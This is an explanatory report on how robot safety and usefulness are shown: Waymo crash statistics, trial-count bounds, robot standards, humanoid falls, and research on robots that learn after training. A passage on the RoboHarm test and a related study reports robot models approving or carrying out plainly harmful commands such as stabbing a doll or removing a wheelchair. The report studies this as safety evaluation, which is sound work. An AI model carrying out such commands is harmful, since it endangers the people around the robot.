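Operators choose to use robots where they expect them to succeed, so a good record reflects both the robot and that choice. Suppose an arm succeeds with 99.5% of easy items and 60% of awkward ones, and a warehouse gives it only the easy 80% of its stock. Its recorded success rate will be 99.5%. If the owner took this as proof that the arm could handle everything and gave it all the stock, the rate would drop to 91.6%, and failures would be about 17 times as frequent. The gap between Vulcan's 90.9%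 and the 73% of requests it appears to have fulfilled is a milder, real example of this effect.

The choice of location also limits what a robot's experience covers. A driverless service that begins on the wide, dry streets of a Phoenix suburb collects data from millions of kilometres of driving, but little of it concerns black ice. Waymo's expansion is informative because the company kept moving into harder places, so each new city tested a prediction based on the previous ones. Most manipulation robots have not yet gone through a comparable series of deployments.

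The absence of robots from a setting does not prove that they cannot work there. Small workshops have no humanoids, but this is weak evidence about what humanoids could do there, because one that works a single shift costs $55 an hour. Failed projects are also easier to miss than successful ones. For example, Blue Jay's retirement appears in a two-sentence note at the top of the article that had introduced it.

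The largest gap in the published data is how often robots need human help. A fleet that needs a person once a minute can look the same from the street as one that needs a person once a week. Outsiders could tell them apart only if the operator published how many jobs the robot was offered, how many it declined, and how often a person stepped in, on site or remotely. Amazon has published the first two figures for Vulcan, covering three months of 2025, and few other operators have published even that.

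## How robots are shown to be safe, and why that narrows their use

A buyer could judge how useful a robot is from how often a person has to step in. Before the robot can work among strangers, its maker also has to show that it rarely hurts anyone, which takes far more evidence. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) of Google DeepMind point out in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements. Nearly all of these may be harmless, but if one mistake in 10,000 injured somebody, the robot would cause an injury about every 100 days.

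### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a robot completes $n$ independent trials without a harmful failure. If the true probability of such a failure is $p$, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a maker needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the maker needs about 47,000 in total.

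Showing that a robot usually works takes far less testing than showing that it is safe. China's first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, require a success rate of at least 90% when one arm grasps rigid objects, and 85% for soft or fragile ones, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A robot could demonstrate the 90% rate with 29 successful grasps and no failures.

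A warehouse arm that stows 300 items an hour for 20 hours a day can complete the 30,000 trials in five days. A household robot that grasps 100 objects a day would need 300 days, and all its trials would come from one home.

The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Suppose all 30,000 trials had only adults at home, while in normal use a toddler is nearby 2% of the time. If the robot fails harmfully in 5% of its actions near a toddler, its overall rate is about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the limit its maker thought it had shown. More trials with only adults would never reveal this. In a closed world, the maker can list the conditions and test each one, or keep toddlers out.

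A maker could also test without a list of conditions, by putting robots in randomly chosen homes and recording what happens. The bound would then cover conditions nobody had thought of, in proportion to how often they occur. But this exposes people to the robot before anyone has shown it to be safe. Robotaxi companies have come closest to collecting evidence this way, after years of testing with a person behind the wheel.

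### What 271 million driverless miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes there with those of human drivers.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
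| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. For the second row, it also raises the human figure, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

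The first row is based on only about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Even allowing for chance, the true reduction is likely to be at least 85%. Waymo's advantage varies with the type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent, but front-to-rear crashes were only 48% less frequent, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

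Outside researchers have found a smaller but still large advantage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer with injuries. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher, though on a small sample. Insurance claims also show an advantage. Over 25.3 million miles, bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models, according to a study summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

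Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead. This method requires no mileage data, but it cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, collects the main objections. Waymo has driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, so its record is weak evidence about safety on faster roads. About half its California mileage is without passengers, so there are fewer people in the car to injure. Waymo replies that airbag deployments don't depend on who is aboard and have fallen about as much as injuries, which largely answers this objection. Missy Cummings, who studies autonomous systems at George Mason University, argues that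 a company can't claim its car is safe without disclosing how much people help it. This doesn't make the crash rates wrong, but they reflect the cars and the remote staff together, and might not hold if the company had fewer staff per car.

The choice of human comparison also matters. In July 2026, Impact NYC claimed in a report that Waymo has a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's existing for-hire cars, although it has fewer injury crashes overall. The newsletter writer Andrew Miller says this is wrong. By Waymo's own figures, a human fleet would have to average more than 90 million miles between serious crashes to have a lower rate, so Impact NYC probably counted different things for the two fleets.

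Some harm never appears in crash statistics. Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on passenger safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, note in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything.

Even this fleet has driven too few miles to show whether it has a lower death rate than human drivers. When Zipper wrote, Waymo cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, and were not directly responsible for either. That rate, about one fatal crash per 64 million miles, looks slightly worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million. But with only two crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 525 million. By the $3/n$ rule, a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it matches human drivers.

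When Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week, the engineer Phil Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would take perhaps 20 years to drive enough miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. The fleet now covers 240 million miles in little more than a year. Koopman has since estimated that a clear comparison would need about 2 billion miles, with some deaths along the way. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would reach that distance in 2035.

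Koopman also argues that companies should "reset the odometer", counting safety miles from zero again, after a major software update, because the new version might be worse. Waymo's fleet is large enough to do this for serious injuries. It now drives about 17 million miles a month, and human drivers would have three or four serious-injury crashes over that distance. A month without any would bring the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate to 0.18 per million miles, just under the human rate of 0.21. Deaths are much rarer, so if Waymo reset its count after every major update, it would never drive enough miles to show whether its death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

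Makers of home robots have nothing comparable. To show that its robots cause fewer than one serious injury per million hours, a company would need 3 million hours of operation with none. A thousand robots working three hours a day would take 1,000 days to reach that total, and any software change during that time would raise Koopman's objection.

### Rules that begin with a stated use

Industrial safety standards avoid this problem by not requiring proof through trials of the whole machine. The maker must first define the machine's limits: what it is for, who will use it, in what space, and what misuse is foreseeable. The maker then lists the hazards within those limits and reduces each one, preferably by design, otherwise with guards or protective devices, and with warnings only as a last resort.

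A typical protective device is a light curtain that stops a robot arm when somebody walks into its cell. Such safety functions often have to average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating that rate by trial would take 3 million hours, or 342 years on one machine running day and night. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of the sensor, relays and wiring, which works because the function is so simple. Nobody has a comparable calculation for a learned policy with billions of parameters. A factory can still use such a policy, because the curtain keeps people safe whatever the policy does. However, somebody has to define in advance what counts as dangerous, in this case a person crossing a line.

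Whether a maker can follow this route with a new robot depends on which rules cover it.

| Rule | Machines it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | New edition published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots outside industry and medicine | 2014 edition; revision listed as unpublished in April 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing mobile robots in industrial environments | Committee draft in June 2026 |
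| EU Machinery Regulation | Most machines sold in the European Union | Applies from January 2027 |

ISO 10218, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers the robot in one part and its installation in the other, because the same arm can be safe behind a fence and dangerous beside a walkway. The 2025 edition incorporated earlier guidance on robots that work next to people, including limits on how hard they may press on different parts of the body. But according to the proposal for a new ISO standard, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover factories. As a result, none of the three standards covers a humanoid in a warehouse.

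ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It was at the committee draft stage in June 2026, with further rounds of comment and voting to come before publication. It will not cover homes. According to DIN, the German standards body, the planned European version also leaves out freezers, explosive atmospheres and dangerous loads such as molten metal. A separate ISO draft, on requirements common to all robots, defines an industrial environment as a workplace where the public has restricted access or none, while a service robot may meet people of any age or ability. The standard for humanoids is thus written for partly closed settings.

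ISO 13482 is the relevant standard for homes. A draft revision that ISO (2024) released for comment extends it from personal care robots to service robots generally. The revision should help with hazards that many homes share, but it can't list the contents of a particular kitchen.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, is binding, unlike the ISO standards. A maker must assess the risks of the machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse. If self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function, an outside body has to check the machine. The regulation also requires an autonomous machine with self-evolving behaviour to stay within its defined task and movement space. These limits are easy to specify for a robot that carries totes between two marked points, but harder for one sold to do whatever its owner asks, because the maker would first have to define the task.

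None of this bans general-purpose robots. ISO standards are usually voluntary, and a maker can argue for safety in other ways. But a maker without a suitable standard has to develop its own safety argument and persuade customers, insurers and sometimes an inspector. That argument is much shorter for a robot with a narrow use. Research offers limited help so far. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, with far fewer on standards or software security.

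### Why a walking robot can't just switch off

The emergency stop on an industrial arm cuts power to the motors, either immediately or after the arm has come to a controlled halt. Brakes then lock the joints and hold the arm in place. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, found in a study of humanoids that most robot standards are written for machines like this, which are either fixed in place or stable when they stand still.

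A humanoid that loses power falls over. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres up and it is already leaning by 5 degrees, it reaches the floor in about a second. The head of a 1.7-metre robot falling like a rigid pole hits the ground at about 7 metres per second. If the robot weighs 70 kilograms and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 480 joules. The Chinese standards advise that humanoids move no faster than 0.5 metres per second near people, and at that speed the same robot has about 9 joules of kinetic energy. A speed limit therefore makes it much less dangerous for a robot to bump into someone, but does almost nothing to reduce the danger of the robot falling on them.

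The alternative is for the robot to lower itself before it loses power. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes the latest humanoid from Agility Robotics, which drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Losing power is far less dangerous once the robot is low and stable, but it needs time to kneel. If kneeling takes two seconds and a person approaches at 1.5 metres per second, the robot has to detect them at least 3 metres away. Warehouse operators can keep corners clear and aisles wide, but in many homes a person can come through a door within arm's reach of the robot.

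Kneeling also depends on the cameras, the balance controller and the motors all working. Engineers trust cutting the power to an arm because almost nothing has to work for it to succeed. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, a parts supplier that helps to draft ISO 25785-1, identifies the new difficulty as designing safety systems for a machine that can lose its stability. A maker that relies on kneeling has to show that the robot can do it reliably, including on a wet floor while holding a heavy box.

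### Hazards that depend on meaning

A robot can also hurt someone with a movement it performs perfectly. Rachman and colleagues open with a request to a care robot: "Run me a bath—nice and toasty." Turning a tap involves no dangerous force or speed, but water at 60°C can cause a serious burn within about five seconds, and an elderly person may not be able to get out in time. At 49°C, such a burn takes several minutes. Engineers call this a semantic hazard because the danger comes from what the objects and the request mean.

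Whether a robot's action is safe can depend on what is around it. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine over a mug and harmful over a hand. Force limits and light curtains can't detect this kind of hazard. A filter that blocks forbidden words can't either, because the request may be worded identically in both cases. The robot has to recognise the hazard from the scene, so a mistake in perception becomes a safety failure. A warehouse owner who keeps out boiling water and children has removed most of these hazards.

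Some requests are harmful in almost any setting. Lindahl (2025) reports a study in which language models had to approve or reject commands for a robot. Every model failed the tests, and they overwhelmingly approved taking away a user's wheelchair, crutch or cane. The study didn't show whether a robot could have carried out the commands.

RoboHarm, a test that the evaluation company RoboCurve published in September 2026, went a step further by using real robot arms on a table. It gave three models five plainly harmful instructions, such as stabbing a baby doll or handling household items in a way that could start a fire or release toxic gas. Each model received each instruction 20 times, for 300 trials in all. iFanr reports the results:

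| Model | Refused | Completed, of the trials it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | about 3% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20% | 34% |
| MolmoAct2, an open VLA | 0% | 6% |

MolmoAct2 has no mechanism for refusing, so its low completion rate reflects a lack of skill. Weak robots have been hard to misuse partly because they are clumsy, and that protection shrinks as they improve. It may shrink faster than their usefulness grows, since a stabbing motion requires less precision than putting a lid back on a box. In a separate test of ordinary desk tasks, such as taking an eraser out of a box and closing the lid, Astra fully completed only 7 of 100 trials, though the tasks in the two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

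RoboCurve itself says that 20 trials per task can distinguish little more than 0% from 100%. Using only five instructions limits the result even more, because a model that always refused one of them and never refused the others would also score 20%. By late September, no independent team had repeated the test. Critics object that a doll isn't a person, and that a robot that refused to jab at objects could not cook. They are right about the doll, but the objection is weaker for instructions that would have produced toxic gas whatever the user intended, although completing the movements in a laboratory did not mean anyone was harmed.

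iFanr considers accidental damage the more serious worry, since Astra had also broken hardware during tests of harmless tasks. Better refusals would not have prevented that. The two problems call for different evidence, because a maker can test refusals with a long list of bad requests, but an accident may follow from any request at all.

### Widening the scope in stages

If a maker can show safety only for conditions it has tested, it makes sense to start with a few conditions and add more. Waymo does this in each new city. At first a specialist sits behind the wheel, then the car drives without one but carries only employees, and later it carries the public. In July 2026 the company was preparing to remove the specialists in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. In Dallas, where the public could already ride on city streets, it planned driverless freeway tests as the last step before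 carrying passengers on freeways.

Expanding in stages limits the number of people exposed to an undiscovered fault. It also makes the cause of a problem easier to find, since little has changed since the previous stage. Evidence from earlier stages keeps some of its value, and insurers have to decide how much. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* treats this as a question of how heavily to weight old miles when a car enters new conditions. Denver, for example, has appreciable snowfall, unlike the cities in Waymo's crash comparison.

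The main objection is that a short stage will miss rare events. If something dangerous happens once in 10 million miles, a 1-million-mile stage has a 90% chance of missing it. A small stage also can't reveal problems that arise only in a large fleet, as in the San Francisco power cut. And after months without an incident, managers may become too confident that the next stage is safe.

Simulation can supply some of the missing events. *TeraSim* (2025) generates continuous traffic in which unusual situations arise without being scripted. In about 6,000 test runs, the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, had about 4 collisions per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate of a human driver. Testing on real roads at that crash rate would have been unacceptable. But the simulator gave the software perfect information about surrounding objects, so the test excluded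 crashes caused by perception errors.

Expanding a robot's use in stages works best when each stage limits the harm a surprise can do, so that safety doesn't depend on having seen every event beforehand. A home robot could start by handling only light, unbreakable objects, at low speed, with no children in the room. Each restriction removes hazards the maker would otherwise have to test for, but it also rules out some of the chores people would buy the robot to do.

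Too much caution about self-driving cars may also cause harm. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. This is because human driving kills about 40,000 people a year in the United States. Folding towels at home injures hardly anyone, so a towel-folding robot would have to be very safe to leave a household no worse off. The argument for accepting some risk is stronger in an understaffed care home, where a resident may fall while waiting for help, but those residents are also the people a robot's mistakes would hurt most.

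## Experiments on robots that learn and adapt after training

No developer can test a home robot in every kitchen it will enter, so the robot has to make some adjustments after it arrives. Helix 2.5 used the same networks in all 30 homes, and nothing that happened in one home changed how it behaved in the next. Researchers have tested the abilities that would let a robot adapt, mostly in separate experiments: detecting a failed action, moving to get a better view, remembering a home, copying a task from one demonstration, and improving with practice. The results are strongest for practice on a fixed task and weakest for memory that has to last for days.

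### Detecting a failed action

Extra time mainly helps systems that notice their errors. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) used extra time to measure how well GPT-6 Astra recovers from errors. On RoboDojo, Astra first studied demonstrations, which were available for every group of tasks except the open-ended ones, and then got up to ten times the usual number of steps. Its success rate roughly tripled, to 81.9%, and it completed about three quarters of the attempts it had left unfinished within the normal limit. Successful recoveries usually involved a change of strategy. While folding glasses, for example, Astra switched to a grasp from the side and checked its grip with a small test lift. The average attempt took more than three hours.

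Astra was worse at detecting whether it had succeeded. In one trial, a mug's handle overlapped a peg in the head camera's image, and Astra identified the mug as hanging on the peg. But the peg had not gone through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. In a jigsaw task, Astra detected that the puzzle was unfinished but not which gap was at fault, so its corrections pulled the pieces apart again.

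Extra steps also can't undo every mistake. When a cup tipped over early in a pouring task, Astra set it upright and carried on, but the liquid had already spilled. In tests on eight real robots, the researchers replaced the step limit with a time limit, normally an hour, because every further attempt takes time and wears the hardware. Astra had no demonstrations in these tests. It succeeded in 17 of 18 trials of picking up and placing rigid objects, but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug.

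An unfamiliar situation is harder to detect than a failure, because the robot has to recognise it before anything goes wrong. One common method trains several copies of a model and treats disagreement between them as a warning. However, the copies may all make the same mistake and give no warning, and even a low false-alarm rate can cause many unnecessary stops. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 movements a day, 100 of them in unfamiliar conditions. A detector that catches 95% of those 100 but also flags 5% of the rest would stop the robot 590 times a day, 495 of them unnecessarily. Cutting false alarms to about 10 a day would require a detector that wrongly flags only one in 1,000 familiar movements.

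### Moving to get a better view

The same researchers asked Astra to put a flower into a vase. The gripper holds the stem from above, so the camera on its wrist cannot see the mouth of the vase. A one-armed robot dropped the flower beside the vase. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm until its camera pointed at the vase's mouth, and then inserted the flower.

Astra moved a camera to see past an obstruction, though nobody had demonstrated this to it. Policies trained by imitation have little chance to learn this behavior, because people who teleoperate a robot usually watch the scene with their own eyes and so rarely move a camera to get a better view. Astra did this in only one task, on two different robots, which is too little evidence to show how reliably it can do so.

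An action can be worth taking just for what it reveals. The usual measure is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty:

$$G = H_{\text{before}} - \mathbb{E}[H_{\text{after}}],$$

where $H$ is the entropy in bits. If a bottle of medicine is equally likely to be in any of four drawers, the uncertainty is 2 bits, and opening one drawer reduces it by 0.81 bits on average. A stored picture that rules out two of the drawers reduces it by a full bit, and the robot doesn't have to move.

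Pezzulo and colleagues describe animals as estimating how informative their surroundings are and exploring more when there is more to learn. They think an AI system must be able to estimate the gaps in its own knowledge if it is to seek out informative experience. In the flower test, Astra moved a camera because the task required it. The test did not involve the further step of exploring without an immediate task, such as looking around a home at a quiet moment to prepare for next week's requests.

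### Remembering a place

HomeBody found the medicine drawer in pictures it had stored while exploring the kitchen. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system that lets a trained policy perform tasks longer than ten minutes. Memory over that span is useful for a single chore, but a household robot would need to remember things for days or months.

In the simulated tests of Astra, every attempt began in a fresh session, with nothing carried over from earlier ones. Even within an attempt, Astra could lose track of what it was doing. Of the study's 12 tests, it had the lowest success rate on one that required it to travel to several destinations in turn, and allowing ten times as many steps raised that rate only modestly. When Astra got stuck on the way to one destination, it sometimes lost its plan and wandered. In another test, it hung a pair of headphones on a stand, went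 back to adjust an earcup, and pulled them off again. In the researchers' prototype of a test closer to home life, Astra could forget side effects of its own actions, such as a refrigerator left open.

A robot's memory of where objects are also goes out of date over days. If residents have a 5% chance of moving an object each day, the chance that it is still where the robot last saw it falls to 49% after two weeks. The robot therefore has to record when it last saw each object and learn how often objects of that kind move, since a sofa may stay in place for years and a phone for minutes. A warehouse avoids most of this problem because its inventory system records every move.

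### Copying a task from a demonstration

In-context learning means learning a task from examples or feedback in the model's input, without changing the model's weights. It is the fastest way to change a robot's behaviour because it requires no retraining. Paxton (2026) argues in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* that a demonstration is also a better instruction than a sentence. A video of someone putting away groceries shows where the milk goes and which way the labels should face, details that the sentence "Put away the groceries" leaves out.

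Several companies have trained robot models to work this way. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that learns a new task in seconds from one example, which can come from a person using a pair of handheld grippers. IoT Tech News reports that the model's average success rate was 59% across ten tasks, which the company calls simple and short. Paxton notes that this ability arises by itself in language models but does not seem to in robot models, and that developers often have to train for it.

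GPT-6 Astra is a partial exception. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboICL*, left its weights frozen and used no trained robot policy. They fill its input with two kinds of experience, recordings of an expert doing the task and a record of what the robot itself has done so far. Both have the same format:

1. the camera pictures and arm positions before an action;
2. the action, a sequence of 5 to 25 small movements for each arm;
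3. a receipt, which for the robot's own actions gives the number of movements it actually carried out and any interruption;
4. the pictures and arm positions afterwards.

The robot may execute only part of what Astra proposed, so without the receipt, Astra could plan its next move from a position the arm never reached.

An attempt produces far more pictures than the limit of 50 per request, so the system keeps the first interaction, the latest one and others spaced across the attempt, and marks the gaps between them. The main version uses 12 excerpts from the demonstration and 12 from the robot's own record, with two pictures each, for a total of up to 48. On four tasks, this even split scored 80.25 out of 100. When the researchers used 22 excerpts from the demonstration and 2 from the robot's own record, the score fell to 60.75. This suggests that the robot needs to know what has happened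 in the current attempt as well as how the task should be done.

Across 30 RoboDojo tasks, RoboICL scored 50.64, compared with 26.86 for Astra in the benchmark team's own set-up and 33.68 for the best specialised policy. These scores include partial credit. By 1 October the strongest rival had reached 39.56, according to 机器之心's *看一遍就会，三星&上交提出RoboICL新方法，GPT-6 Astra多项机器人操控评测全面领先* (2026). RoboICL's score includes zeros for seven tasks that the researchers stopped testing, so a full test could only have raised it.

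The demonstration itself accounts for less of this than one might expect. On a smaller panel of ten tasks, a single demonstration raised the average score from 45.6 to 60.6. Two tasks accounted for the whole gain, with building a tower rising from 16 to 100 and folding clothes from 4 to 84. The average across the other eight fell slightly, and sorting objects dropped from 100 to 71. With only five layouts per task, some of these changes are due to chance, but the pattern makes sense because a demonstration helps most when the movement is the hard part, and Astra could already sort objects.

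Liu and colleagues then tested a real arm on fitting a peg into a hole, folding a towel and building a bridge. The average score across the three tasks rose from 14.45 without a demonstration to 63.33 with one and 78.89 with three. Each average is based on 15 trials. With three demonstrations, the arm fitted the peg fully into the hole in two of five attempts.

Folding the towel was also a small test of how the robot handles unfamiliar objects. With three demonstrations, the robot scored 100 on the towel it had seen, 90 on a new one, and 40 on a larger one. Each test required the same diagonal fold, but the robot followed the demonstrated movement too closely and did not reliably adjust to the towel's size.

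*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found the same weakness in a different method. Astra studied demonstrations and wrote its own notes and programs before the test. On four humanoid tasks, these notes raised success from 70.8% to 90.8%, but they helped less as tasks differed more from the demonstrations. In RoboDojo, Astra did worst on the open-ended tasks, for which it had only notes from other kinds of task.

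### Adjusting to a damaged body

A robot may also have to adapt when its own body changes. Skild AI, a robotics company, trained one walking controller in simulation on about 100,000 different robot bodies. No single way of walking suits them all, so the controller has to infer from recent movements what kind of body it is controlling. In demonstrations the company published in 2025, the controller kept robots moving after a joint locked or a leg lost its lower part.

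This is in-context learning without a teacher, since the robot learns from its own stumbles. Walking suits this kind of learning because the robot takes a step or two every second, and each step immediately shows whether the adjustment worked. A robot that drops one plate a week gets much less evidence that its gripper is wearing out.

### Learning from practice and correction

Paxton's demonstrations show a robot what to do but contain few of the mistakes it will make. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) trained a successor to π0.5 on its own attempts, using a form of reinforcement learning called Recap.

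1. The robot attempts a task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts takes over by teleoperation to correct a mistake.
2. Every time step costs 1 point, and a failed attempt loses a large number of points at the end. Fast successes therefore score best.
3. A second network, the value function $V$, learns to predict from the camera pictures how many points the robot will still lose. In an attempt that is going well, $V$ is minus the number of steps left.
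4. For each short stretch of $N$ steps, the system calculates the advantage, which measures whether the robot did better than expected:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

5. Stretches with an advantage above a threshold get the label "positive", and the others get "negative". Human corrections always count as positive.
6. The policy trains on all the data, with the label as an extra line of text in its input. In use, the robot always receives the label "positive".

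Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take 400 more steps. If it predicts only 300 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is $-50 - 300 + 400 = +50$, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the arm instead crumples the shirt and the estimate rises to 600, the advantage is $-250$. The value function therefore also detects failures, and the researchers show one attempt in which it marked such a mistake.

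The label improves behaviour through Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(a \mid o, +) = \pi(a \mid o)\,\frac{P(+ \mid o, a)}{P(+ \mid o)}.$$

If the robot used two grips equally often, and 80% of the stretches with one were labeled positive but only 20% with the other, asking for a positive action makes it choose the better grip 80% of the time. The network also learns from bad attempts what "negative" looks like, whereas ordinary imitation would have to discard or copy them. The corrections serve the same purpose as in DAgger, but a person steps in only when the robot is in trouble.

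Practice more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Most of the increase in completions per hour must have come from speed, because cutting failures from 20% to 10%, for example, would raise successes by only an eighth. Success rates passed 90% on every task except folding varied laundry, which was tested with a button-up shirt.

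| Task | Attempts in each round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt | 300, all without help | 50% more completions per hour; success above 90% after the first round |
| Assemble a box | 600 without help, 360 with corrections | Completions per hour fell at first, then doubled in the second round |
| Fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600, all without help | 97% success from a starting position that often defeated the earlier policy |

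Each T-shirt attempt was limited to 200 seconds, so a round took less than 17 hours of robot time, divided among four robots. This is far less than "weeks". The main requirement is human labor, since somebody has to judge every attempt, correct some of them, and set up the next. Retraining took an average of another 200 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

The most important limitation for open settings, stated in the conference version of *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), is that the researchers tested each robot in the place where it had practised. A model trained this way folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, but that was a demonstration, without a success rate. The measured gains therefore show how a robot can become good at its job in a café or a factory. They make bounded settings more attractive, because practice helps most where the task stays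 the same.

A newer method needs far less practice but improves only a small part of a task. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) leaves the large model frozen and trains a small network to adjust that model's movements. The small network runs on the robot and updates hundreds of times a second, so it can improve after each attempt. With 15 minutes of robot data, collected over two hours, a robot learned to insert an Ethernet plug in a median of 66 time steps. The original model needed 228, and people controlling the robot remotely needed 146. Astra failed this sort of task in all 11 attempts, though with different robots and no practice.

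### Keeping old skills

A network that trains on a new task tends to lose some of what it learned before. The researchers who built LIBERO in 2023 designed it to measure this. A policy learns a series of $K$ simulated tasks one after another, and after each one the researchers test it again on the earlier ones. If $c_{k,j}$ is the success rate on task $k$ after the policy has learned task $j$, the forgetting of task $k$ is

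$$F_k = \frac{1}{K-k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{K}\left(c_{k,k} - c_{k,j}\right).$$

For example, a robot might fold towels successfully 90% of the time at first, 70% after learning to load a dishwasher, and 50% after learning to water plants. Its forgetting score for towels is the average of the 20- and 40-point drops from its initial rate, or 30 points. In the LIBERO tests, networks trained only on each new task learned that task best but lost much of their skill at earlier ones. Mixing in stored examples from earlier tasks reduced the loss. These networks were much smaller than today's VLAs, which may forget less.

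Physical Intelligence has so far mostly avoided the problem. In each round of practice, π∗0.6 starts from the original pre-trained model and trains on all the data collected for one task, which produces a separate specialist model for each task. The Ethernet method keeps the large model frozen, so training can't damage it. Both solutions work well for a robot with one job, but a household robot with 50 chores would need 50 specialists and a way to choose between them.

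Another option is to train one new model on what the specialists have learned. The company's π0.7 learned partly from recordings of robots running other policies, and according to Live in the Future it matched the specialists at making coffee, folding laundry and assembling boxes. This method preserves old skills but requires the manufacturer to do a large retraining run. A robot could learn its owner's habits this way only if it sent recordings out of the house.

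### Whether action has to come first

All of these systems added practice to a model that had already learned from text, pictures or other people's recordings. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that animals learn in the reverse order, first building a model of the world by acting in it, and that humans later attach language to that model. A child handles things that break before learning the word "fragile", while a robot built on a language model learns the word first.

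As a rat explores a box, place cells in its hippocampus each fire at a particular location, while grid cells in a neighbouring region each fire at many points that form a hexagonal lattice. Together they act as a map, which the brain updates as the animal moves. The brain later uses the same circuits for more abstract things. In one experiment, rats held down a lever while a tone changed pitch, and released it at a target frequency. Cells of the same kind fired at particular pitches, much as they fire at particular locations when a rat explores a box.

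The other example is how animals distinguish the effects of their own movements from outside events. When an animal moves, its brain sends the sensory areas a copy of the motor command, or a prediction of the sensations it should produce. These areas subtract the expected sensations from the actual ones, and what remains probably came from the world. A robot with such a mechanism could detect failure directly. If it tried to grasp a mug's handle and felt no resistance, the mismatch would show that it had missed. RoboICL's receipts do part of this by comparing the movement Astra ordered with the one the arm made, but they contain no prediction of what the robot should see or feel.

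Grid cells are also an argument against the conclusion. Pezzulo and colleagues report that grid cell activity can appear before an animal has any experience of navigating. Evolution has prepared a map, which the animal calibrates by moving. Pre-training on other people's data might do the same for a robot, which would then need only a little action to calibrate what it had learned. V-JEPA 2-AC was trained this way, first on a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Generalist AI reports that its GEN-1 model was pre-trained without robot data and then needed only about an hour of it to learn each task it demonstrated.

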